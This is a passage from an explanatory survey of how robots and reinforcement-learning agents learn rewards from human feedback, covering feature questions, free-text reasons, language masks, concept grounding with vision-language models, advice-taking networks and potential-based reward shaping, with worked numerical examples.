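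The labels also come from different people. A builder can pay staff to rank clips, but a customer who has to make 162 choices before the car changes lanes comfortably will probably give up. The reduction in labelling applies again to each new target, so an owner who wants one walk for the day and another for the night benefits twice.

Guan and colleagues also tried to discover attributes without labels, using a network that compresses clips into a few numbers. The network grouped clips that looked alike but didn't arrange them in any meaningful order, so a word like "softer" had nothing to refer to.

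Later work involved people. *AlignDiff* (2023) used human labels as well as synthetic ones, and had human evaluators sort videos by the strength of an attribute. The evaluators matched the intended order more often with AlignDiff's videos than with those of competing methods. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people corrected a robot with comparative phrases, and a network learned to represent phrases and movements in the same space. Users' ratings were 23.9% higher on average than with learning from choices between clips, but the method was only 11.3% more time-efficient. The tasks and methods differ from those of Guan and colleagues, but the small gain in time efficiency suggests that "40 times fewer answers" should not be read as "40 times less work".

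### Naming the reason for a choice

People can also name a quality while they compare two clips. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car a driving style by asking a person which drive in each pair they preferred and which feature was most responsible for the difference. A feature is a measurable property of a drive, and the study used seven, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the system learns the weights from the person's answers.

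The choice between drives follows the Bradley–Terry model. For the second question, the probability that the person names feature f is

P(f) = exp(β · w_f · |d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β · wᵢ · |dᵢ|)

where w is a feature's weight for this person, d is how much the two drives differ in it, and β is how reliable the answers are. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that they care about and that differs a lot between the drives.

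Suppose drive A is faster than drive B by one unit and keeps one unit further from other cars. The program has two possible explanations of the passenger's preferences. She cares either only about distance or only about speed, with a weight of 2 in each case. Under both explanations, she has an 88% probability of choosing A, so her choice can't distinguish them. If she then names distance, that answer has a probability of 88% under the first explanation and 12% under the second, taking β as 1 and considering only these two features. A belief that started at 50:50 moves to 88:12.

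Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known. A passenger who picks the wrong drive can therefore still give useful information by naming the right feature. The program chooses each pair of drives to rule out as many sets of weights as possible, whatever the passenger answers.

In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, the extra question led to more accurate rewards, even when the simulated answers contained errors. Ten students then answered 20 queries of each type. In new traffic situations, they preferred the drive learned with feature questions to the one learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of queries, but a query with a feature question requires two answers, so the study doesn't show how much the students' extra effort contributed.

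In a pilot study, people also seemed to compare drives more accurately when they were asked the feature question. The estimate of β for comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means people would pick a drive whose reward was one point higher 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. Thinking about features may have helped them, but the program also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare, and the pilot didn't separate the two causes.

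A more realistic model of users doesn't necessarily help an algorithm whose other parts weren't designed for it. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, the program learned better when users could answer "I don't know" to a feature question. But when the researchers also gave the program a model of when users would give that answer, its performance on the same set of true weights fell to about the level of learning without feature questions. They suspect that the rule for choosing queries works badly with this model.

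### What people leave out

A person who explains a choice by one feature may also reveal that the others didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this inference to create extra training data. In its main task, people compared mushrooms with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Suppose two mushrooms differ in all six, and someone prefers the first because of its colour and smell. The method assumes she would make the same choice if the mushrooms swapped any combination of the other four features, which turns one answer into 2⁴, or 16, comparisons. EXPAND similarly blurs everything outside the boxes in an image and keeps the trainer's verdict.

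The method also asks which mushroom is better in each feature. It combines both kinds of answer in one loss:

L = (1 − β) · L_choice + β · L_features

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features. β, which is a weight here rather than a reliability, worked best at 0.5. Each feature can be scored separately only because the total reward is a weighted sum. Peng and colleagues point out that some preferences don't split up in this way. For example, someone may prefer footballs to basketballs without caring about size, colour or bounce.

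With simulated answers, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered, because the program could then safely swap the other five. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted each real written description, such as a request for few stops, into a list of relevant features.

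In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of query, the full method again learned the most accurate rewards. The participants worked from reward functions that Peng and colleagues gave them, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to prefer. People with preferences of their own may find it harder to name every feature that influences them. If a passenger mentions a car's distance from a cyclist but not its speed, because the distance bothered her more, the swapped examples will teach the car that speed is irrelevant. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, and don't assume that an unmentioned feature never matters.

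### Reasons in free text

Both methods need a list of features that the program can measure. ReCouPLe, which Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, developed, accepts reasons written as ordinary sentences. A language model converts the sentence into a vector ψ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another network converts the clip into a vector φ of the same length, which the method splits in two:

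φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The first part points in the direction of the reason, and the second contains everything else. If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Both parts contribute to the reward. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice, and the stricter version of the method also pushes the second part to contribute equally to the rewards of both clips. A colour that happens to accompany the preferred object can then have little influence on the reward.

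In the test, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, and the test swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, a reward learned from choices alone identified the better clip 54% of the time. Training on a second task with the opposite colours raised this to 60%. An adaptation of the method from Peng and colleagues, which treated the reason as one more thing to predict, reached 62%, and the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, it reached 78%. With four tasks, however, ReCouPLe scored 86% for pulling the cube, below the 91% of the reward learned from choices alone.

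The reasons were synthetic and always correct. The method also depends on how the language model represents words, because a reason affects the reward only as far as its vector overlaps with the vector for the task description. The cube test was a favourable case because the description already mentioned "the larger cube". A passenger's reason such as "it made me nervous" may have little in common with "drive to the station".

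Making a network predict a reason doesn't force its reward to depend on that reason. This may explain the mixed results of Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 350 comparisons of routes for a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" for the reasons. One output of their network predicts the reward and another predicts the tags, so the reward output is free to ignore whatever the network has learned about reasons. They also tried a penalty, unrelated to reasons, on rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which route, judged the results. With the learned reward at its higher weight, these were:

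| Training | Robot reached the goal | Annotators preferred the route |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The tags clearly helped compared with choices alone, but the penalty helped more and didn't require anyone to give a reason. At the lower weight, combining reasons with the penalty gave the highest success rate, 78.3%, compared with 75.0% for the penalty alone. A comparison without the penalty would have made the reasons look much more valuable than they were.

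The robot can also name the feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations in which a person has paid attention to some features and neglected others. When someone shows a robot how to carry coffee, for example, she may carefully avoid a laptop but forget about the distance to other people. The robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop and treats the weight for distance to people as unknown. It then shows her two movements that differ in this distance and asks her to focus on it. In simulation, starting from this corrected belief improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference learning when there were few queries. In a user study, the corrected belief and the request to focus each helped, and they helped more together. The calculation assumes that a person asked to focus on one feature ignores all others, so if she chooses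 a movement because it is smoother, the robot will attribute her choice to distance.

### Language that says what to ignore

Naming what matters can help even without comparisons. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates a movement and adds a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop". The method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. One demonstration fits many rewards, because a path around the laptop may also happen to pass close to a person.

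The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person. A language model reads the sentence and produces a mask m, with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. During training, the program alters one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|

If the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7 when the table's height changes, the loss is 0.3. If it falls because the laptop has moved, there is no loss. This is the same invariance loss that EXPAND uses, except that the person writes a sentence instead of drawing a box, and the input is a set of numbers describing the scene instead of pixels.

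In simulation, a method that gave the sentence to the reward network as an ordinary input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty method. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to 33% more demonstrations than the penalty method, and did badly when the language model supplied the masks. If a mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, setting it to zero removes that information permanently, whereas a penalty only discourages the network from using it, and the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty. The predictor-based image masks in ViSaRL and Ex-AGIL had the same weakness.

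People sometimes give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. The program then gives a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it to explain the difference. The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. With vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers the model marked as relevant were relevant. Clarifying the instructions first raised this to 71%, though the share of relevant numbers that the model found fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. Missing a relevant number is the worse error, because training then reduces the reward's dependence on something the person cares about.

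Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. Movements chosen using the learned rewards fell short of the best available ones. Compared with using the sentence as an ordinary input, masks from the language model reduced this shortfall by 44.8%, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

A mask can only select from features the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits the list of features. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. Each type of edit addresses a different fault. In a small grid world, a competing method that could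 only add features earned the full reward when a feature was missing, but when an existing feature was too narrow, it got only 59% of the way from the worst possible reward to the best.

FLEX adds a feature by having the language model write code for it, which works when the feature has a simple formula, such as the distance between objects with known positions. Many qualities that people can name have no such formula, so a person has to supply examples instead. These can be feature traces, in which she guides the robot from states with more of the quality to states with less.

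## What happens when the agent does not know the concept a person needs?

A car can follow a passenger's advice to slow down for black ice only if it can detect black ice. A concept's grounding is the link from its name to the pixels or numbers the agent works with, often a classifier that detects whether the concept is present in an image. Agents with concept bottlenecks rely on a list of concepts that someone chose in advance. If a user needs a concept that isn't on the list, the agent has to learn it, or the user has to go back to giving scores and comparisons.

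### A vocabulary for both sides

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems need to share a vocabulary of symbols with people, even if the systems don't reason in symbols themselves. Otherwise people would have to learn to read the systems' internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as videos, movements and marked images. The researchers think raw data alone would demand too much of people in complex tasks. They point out that people coin words even for skills they learn mostly by practice, such as moves in basketball. People must also already understand the symbols, since a network's own abstractions may not match any human word.

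Someone first has to collect the concepts, which can come from users, developers or documents about the task. A database for each field would let the developers of many systems share this work. Each concept then needs a grounding that matches what the user means by the word. People mostly agree on what everyday words like "cup" or "door" mean, so labels from paid annotators are good enough for those, but specialised terms may need examples from the people who use them.

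The system must also detect when it lacks a concept. This is hardest when people give advice without words, because the system may explain the advice with the concepts it already has. If a car has a concept for rain but none for ice, and its driver brakes gently on cold, wet mornings, the car may learn to brake gently in rain. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that a system always keep some uncertainty about such explanations.

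Kambhampati and colleagues' paper is a research proposal, and its case studies don't compare symbolic advice with the alternatives. In one, EXPAND, an object detector lets trainers select objects instead of drawing boxes. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that systems that learn their own representations often outperform systems built on human ones, so their argument concerns only how people and machines communicate. Even for communication, symbols are a poor fit for tacit skills, which people can recognise or perform but not describe. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of a simulated robot's behaviour to teach it to do a backflip, and it is hard to see which list of concepts would have taught it the same skill.

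Groundings are also noisy, which matters most for rare concepts. Suppose 2% of a car's camera images show black ice, and a classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without ice. In 1,000 images, it flags 19 of the 20 icy ones and 49 of the other 980, so 72% of its warnings are false. The case for a shared vocabulary therefore depends on how much people can put what they want into words, and on how easily and accurately a system can ground those words.

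### Keeping out of the storage area

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that learns a missing concept by asking the user yes-or-no questions. In the paper's example, a simple version of Minecraft on a 7-by-7 grid, the agent has to deliver a ladder to a target. It can make a ladder from a plank at a crafting station, or fetch a broken ladder from a storage area and repair it at the station. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no classifier for "in storage area".

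The obvious way to train a classifier for the concept is to show the user random images and ask whether the agent is in the storage area. Soni and colleagues wanted 100 positive and 200 negative examples. If the agent were in the storage area in 2% of states, finding 100 positive examples at random would take about 5,000 questions.

PRESCA finds examples of an unknown concept faster by using its causal link to a concept the system can already detect. For example, the agent can pick up a broken ladder only in the storage area. If PRESCA can detect "has broken ladder", it lets the agent act at random until this becomes true. The agent must have been in the storage area just before the change, so PRESCA saves that earlier state as a seed example without asking the user. It repeats this until it has 40 seeds. The user has to supply the causal link unless a symbolic model of the task already contains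 it.

The agent then takes a few random steps from a seed, and the program asks the user about the states along the way. In most of these states the agent is still in the storage area, because a few random steps rarely take it out. For negative examples, the program asks about random states, and the agent is in the storage area in few of them. A small image network learns the concept from the user's answers.

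The search takes longer if the system can detect only "has ladder". Just before the agent obtains a ladder, it has either a broken ladder or planks, so the system has to ask the user which. The system also needs a classifier for "has broken ladder" before it can look for the storage area. This intermediate classifier only has to be good enough to find seeds, so PRESCA uses patches to train it with fewer questions.

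The user draws a box around the relevant part of each of 15 seed images. A network that has learned to compress and reconstruct small patches converts each box into a list of numbers, which the program compares with the lists for every patch of the same size in a large set of random images. An image's score for a box is that of its best-matching patch. For each box, the program labels the top-scoring 5% of images as positive. It labels the 75% of images with the lowest average scores across all boxes as negative. PRESCA thus uses a box to find other images that show the same thing, whereas EXPAND uses it to create altered copies of one image.

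These automatic labels contain errors. The program therefore tracks how often the rough classifier leads it to useful states. The lower this success rate falls, the more often it asks the user for ordinary labels to train a better classifier. It never uses automatic labels for the final concept, because that classifier changes the agent's reward:

R′ = R − 2 if the classifier detects "in storage area", and R′ = R otherwise

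In the original game, delivering the ladder earned 1 point and picking up the broken one earned 2, so an agent without advice would always choose the storage area. With the penalty, entering the area and picking up the ladder takes at least two steps inside and loses at least 4 points. The total is then at most −1, compared with 1 for using the plank, ignoring a small deduction for every step. Passing through one wrongly flagged state also loses 2 points, twice what the agent earns for delivering the ladder.

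Agents trained with PRESCA delivered the ladder on all ten maps and never entered the storage area. An agent trained on the original rewards also delivered it every time, but always went through the storage area. The number of questions depended on how many causal links separated the storage area from a known concept:

| Concept known at the start | Causal links | Questions with patches | Boxes drawn | Questions without patches |
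|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Has ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

With one link, the program needed 300 examples and asked only slightly more than 300 questions. With longer chains, each box saved about ten questions. The system keeps the new concept, so later users could name it without giving any labels, but Soni and colleagues didn't test this with a series of users.

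The experiment covers one game, and its simulated user answered every question correctly. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for every state and action and isn't practical for a robot with a camera. "In storage area" is also easy to ground, because the area has a definite boundary and one small part of the image shows whether the concept is true. Soni and colleagues argue that learning the same preference from comparisons would take far more feedback, but they didn't test this.

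### A correction that fits no known feature

A PRESCA user tells the system which concept is missing, but someone who sees a robot arm carrying coffee over her laptop may just push the arm aside. The robot then has to infer the reason for the push, even if its features don't include distance from the laptop.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test for this situation. The robot's reward R is a weighted sum of the features it knows, with weights θ. The robot models the path the person chooses as

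P(path | θ, β) = exp(β · R(path)) / Σ exp(β · R(p)), summed over all possible paths p

where β is how closely the person's choice follows the reward. Other methods usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with the weights. Suppose there are three possible paths, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under one set of weights. If the person pushes the arm onto the path with a reward of 0, the probability of that choice is 9% with β at 1 and 33% with β at 0. The push is therefore evidence for a low β. If β is low whatever the weights, no combination of known features explains the push.

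The test can miss a gap in the robot's knowledge. A push away from the laptop may also lower the arm towards the table, and a robot with a feature for table height can then attribute most of the push to that feature and the rest to the person's clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the robot has a wider range of rewards to choose from. The robot then needs much more human input to detect that no single reward explains all of it.

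In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) added a way to learn the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. The person holds the arm directly above the laptop, where closeness to the laptop is greatest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain that the robot doesn't ask her for a numeric rating of each position because it would need a great many ratings and people are unreliable at giving them.

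Every state in a trace should score higher than all the states after it. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the main experiment, therefore gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 7,410. A network learns from these pairs how to score states, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ten traces also provide 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states. Training pushes the two states in each pair towards the same score, so that scores from different traces are on the same scale.

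The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push to update that weight. If the push reduced the path's total closeness to the laptop from 5 to 2, the penalty for closeness rises by 3α, where α is the step size. The robot then plans a new path.

On a real robot arm with seven joints, ten traces from an expert were enough to learn most of the six features tested. The hardest feature, which penalised hitting two objects and, less strongly, passing between them, was learned only approximately. The learned rewards were more accurate than those of a network trained on whole demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states on average.

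In a user study, 12 people taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. An expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the participants taught only part of the reward. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A person who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know where a trace should start. In the 2022 experiments, people taught every feature from scratch, and the advantage over learning from demonstrations was less clear when novices gave the traces.

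A trace can also teach the wrong feature, because moving the arm changes its position relative to everything in the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) put a cup beside the laptop. From traces of the arm's movement, every model they tested learned to avoid the area where the cup and laptop had originally stood, instead of learning that only the laptop mattered. With their method, FERRET, a person can move the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion, so only the laptop can explain the change. One version, which receives the arm's position relative to each object, then learned a feature close to the correct one. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* failed even with these edits. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so the results don't show whether users would find it natural to correct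 a robot by moving objects.

Sometimes the robot already has the feature, but the person neglected it in her demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot detects this from how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the robot tells her that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a user study, people gave more informative demonstrations with this guidance than without it. The method works only for features the robot already has.

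### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can often answer a question such as "Is the cabinet open?" without any training on that concept. Its answers could replace most of the 303 that PRESCA needed, if the model is accurate enough. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator in 2024, and even in the two tasks where it did best, 30% (door) and 13% (obstacle) of its labels were wrong. The agents trained on those labels got concepts wrong at about the same rates, 31% and 13%.

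Newer models make far fewer errors on similar questions. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) gave models three worked examples and had them list the objects in an image and the relations between them, such as which block is on top of which. The paper measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model lists every true fact and no false ones. On photographs of blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 for both objects and relations. In simulated kitchens, where the objects are smaller and harder to tell apart, it scored 1.00 for objects but only 0.85 for relations. Two smaller models scored 0.70 and 0.75 for relations. People still had to write the list of possible relations, so the models helped ground concepts but did not help collect them.

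Average accuracy can hide a concept that a model often gets wrong. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model judged facts for two real robots and was right 98.5% of the time for one and 86.7% for the other. For the second robot, it was always right about four of the six concepts but only 60% of the time about the other two. A single wrong fact can make a robot's plan fail, and if the errors on those two concepts are independent, the model gets both right in 36% of cases.

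Some errors are unrelated to how well the model interprets images. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that has to fetch a bowl from a closed cabinet. No image shows the bowl, so a model that must answer yes or no has to guess where it is. In another task, a radio behind the robot's gripper led the model to predict incorrectly that the robot was holding a book.

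Azran and colleagues reduced the damage by using the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to "true" and "false" instead of only its final answer. If the most likely answer is "null", meaning that the model can't tell, the robot's belief stays the same. Otherwise the robot combines the evidence from successive images by multiplying the odds. For example, a 50% belief in "holding the book" rises to about 90% after two images that give it probabilities of 70% and 80%. The robot then looks for a plan that works in all the most likely situations, such as opening the cabinet before reaching for the bowl.

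| Task length | Success with yes-or-no answers | Success with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 87% |
| Medium | 21% | 57% |
| Long | 0% | 67% |

Both columns used groundings from the same model, so much of the harm from noisy groundings came from treating them as certain. Using probabilities didn't remove the errors, though. On the long tasks, the robot's first plan was valid only 22% of the time with either method, and the robot had to recover by planning again. A reinforcement learner that uses a grounding in its reward, as PRESCA does, could scale the penalty by the classifier's probability, but these experiments tested planning, not learning from rewards.

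Azirar and colleagues report success rates of 92%, 88% and 40% on three difficulty levels of household tasks from the same benchmark. Their system received written descriptions of the scenes, while Azran and colleagues used camera images and removed all information about hidden objects. The higher rates on the two easier levels therefore don't show that the newer model is better at interpreting images.

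Language models can also help detect missing concepts. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses one to propose features that would explain a person's demonstrations. In FLEX, a language model first checks whether the robot's existing features cover a person's correction, and proposes a new feature only if they don't. A correction in words is easier to interpret than a push, because a person who says "laptop" has named the missing concept. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX higher than the 2024 method for task performance and for understanding what they meant.

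*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gave its study participants preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and reports that its method fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. A model can work out why someone would keep coffee away from a laptop, but it can't work out that a user wants the robot to avoid one particular chair because her cat sleeps there. It can probably recognise a chair without labels, but she still has to tell it which chair to avoid.

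Some concepts don't have a word yet. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. The paper demonstrates the idea with one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied. A model can't learn what a new word means from everyday use, so people have to teach the meaning in some other way.

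## How do rules and formal task descriptions become rewards or limits on action?

Once an agent can detect facts such as "at the line" and "has stopped", a person can combine them into rules, for example that a car must stop at the line before entering the junction. A program can apply such a rule with varying strictness. At the loosest, it uses the rule only to set some initial Q-values, which later experience can overwrite. At the strictest, it removes every action that could break the rule.

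### Rules built into the value network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) wrote rules directly into the neural network that calculates the agent's Q-values. A person watched the agent learn and could add advice at any time in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a lecture on an earlier version of the method, gives an example from the video game Maclin and Shavlik used: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north.

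The program turns each rule into new units in the network. Suppose each condition is 1 when true and 0 when false. A unit that multiplies both conditions by 4, adds the results and subtracts 6 gets 2 when both are true, −2 when only one is, and −6 when neither is. The unit is strongly active only when the whole "if" part holds, so a connection from it to the output for "move east" raises that action's Q-value in that case. The second move depends on remembering the previous step, so another unit becomes active if the first one was active a step ago and the agent then moved east. This unit raises the Q-value of "move north".

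These units have adjustable weights, so reinforcement learning keeps changing them. If the advice is to move east and this often leads into a trap, the low rewards gradually weaken the advice's influence. The person only has to supply the rule, in terms the system can detect. But there is no guarantee that the agent will follow good advice, or of how quickly it will drop bad advice.

In the experiment that Nandivada describes, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, compared with 1.32 for agents that trained for all 3,000 episodes without advice. The effects matched the content of the advice. Agents with rules for eliminating enemies captured 0.44 enemies on average instead of 0.15, and agents with rules for escaping when surrounded survived for 46.2 steps instead of 32.7.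 Agents reached about the same reward whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, doubted that the method saves training, since the extra units need training too. Both groups had the same number of episodes, so the results show that advised agents play better after equal training, but not how much sooner they reach a given level. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, later turned advice into a penalty in the learner's loss and reduced the penalty's weight during training.

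### Spending a few questions on rules

In Maclin and Shavlik's method, the adviser had to notice when the agent needed help. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the learner decide when to ask. Its method, RAEL, describes each state by facts about objects, such as "left of ladder", and learns Q-values with decision trees that use these facts.

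After each round of training, the agent plays test games and the program looks for the state in which the policy is least certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(s) = − Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s), summed over the actions a

If the policy gives each of four actions a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one action 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.59. The program shows an expert the state with the highest entropy, where the policy is most uncertain. The expert names the best actions and can mark the facts that justify them. In the submarine game Seaquest, one state consisted of eight facts about divers, direction and oxygen. The expert advised moving up and marked only "oxygen low", so the advice applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are.

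When stored advice fits the current state, the agent follows it with a probability that can shrink during training. If the agent takes the advised action, the program also raises its training target:

target = max( Q(advised action), highest Q-value among the other actions + δ )

If the advised action has a Q-value of 1.0, the best alternative has 1.4, and the margin δ is 0.1, the target for the advised action is 1.5. Golivand and colleagues call the advice a soft constraint because the agent doesn't have to follow it and can adapt if the advice is bad. But the formula is stricter than that description. Whenever the agent takes the advised action, the formula sets that action's target above the Q-values of all the others, however little reward the action has earned.

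The limit was three questions in Kangaroo, a climbing game, and five in Seaquest. After 300,000 training steps, the average return in Kangaroo was 51 when the expert named only actions and 55 when the expert also marked facts. In Seaquest, marking facts raised the return much more, from 40 to 110. Three other learners scored 0 in Kangaroo and at most about 20 in Seaquest, but those that rely mainly on neural networks normally train for millions of steps.

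Golivand and colleagues also had GPT-5 write a few rules for good play and checked how many of them each policy satisfied:

| Advice | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Actions only | 75% | 44% |
| Actions and relevant facts | 100% | 75% |

The two measures don't always agree. In Kangaroo, marking facts satisfied the last of the four rules but hardly raised the return. Golivand and colleagues had removed the thrown coconuts and the missiles from the games. The paper reports no study with human participants, so it doesn't show how well people would choose the relevant facts.

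One piece of advice backfired in a version of Kangaroo without threats, which the agent could learn unaided. Given the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in advance, the agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again, because the inflated Q-value made the ladder worth returning to. Checking the policy against GPT-5's rules only partly revealed the problem. With the ladder rule alone, the policy still satisfied all three of GPT-5's rules for this version, but it satisfied only two when the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards.

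### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards have long caused loops like the one at the ladder. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

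Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that doesn't create such loops. A person gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Klassen illustrates it with a road of four positions leading to a goal. Each move costs 1 point, except the last, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. A plain bonus of 3 for each step forward makes that step worth 2 points while a step back still costs 1, so going back and forth earns a point every two moves for ever. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward gains 3 extra points and a step back loses them again. Going back and forth then costs 2 points,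 exactly as it did before anyone added a reward.

The proof that the best policy stays the same takes a few lines. Let Q* be the Q-values under the best possible policy. They satisfy

Q*(s,a) = E[ R + γ · max Q*(s′,a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again inside the maximum:

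Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max ( Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The reward on the right is now the shaped reward, R + F. The equation therefore has the same form as the original, but it applies to the shaped task and has Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ, from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. At the stop sign, where the potential is 5, Q-values of 8, −2 and −20 become 3, −7 and −25, and stopping at the line is still best.

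The guarantee holds even if the person's potentials are badly wrong, though bad potentials can slow learning. It requires the potential to depend only on the state and to be zero wherever an episode can end. If the potential were high in one of those end states, the agent could gain by ending the episode there. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that extra rewards of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

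Wiewiora (2011) proved that starting an agent's Q-values at the potentials leads to the same updates throughout learning as giving it shaping rewards. Shaping is therefore close to what Maclin and Shavlik did, because it gives the agent a starting estimate while the task's own rewards determine which actions are best.

Potential-based rewards are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, so they don't suit advice that is meant to change it. The user of PRESCA wanted the agent to stay out of the storage area even though the game rewarded going in. PRESCA's penalty of 2 points for each state in the area isn't potential-based, so it can change the best policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics also relied on simpler extra rewards without this guarantee, and the studies that found faster learning with potentials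 mostly used grid worlds or other small systems.

Potentials can also mark progress through the stages of a task. In one of the experiments Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of stages completed and t is a rough estimate of the total number of steps. If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so each flag in the right order adds 8 points. To calculate this, the program had to include the number of collected flags in the state, because the agent's position alone doesn't reveal it.

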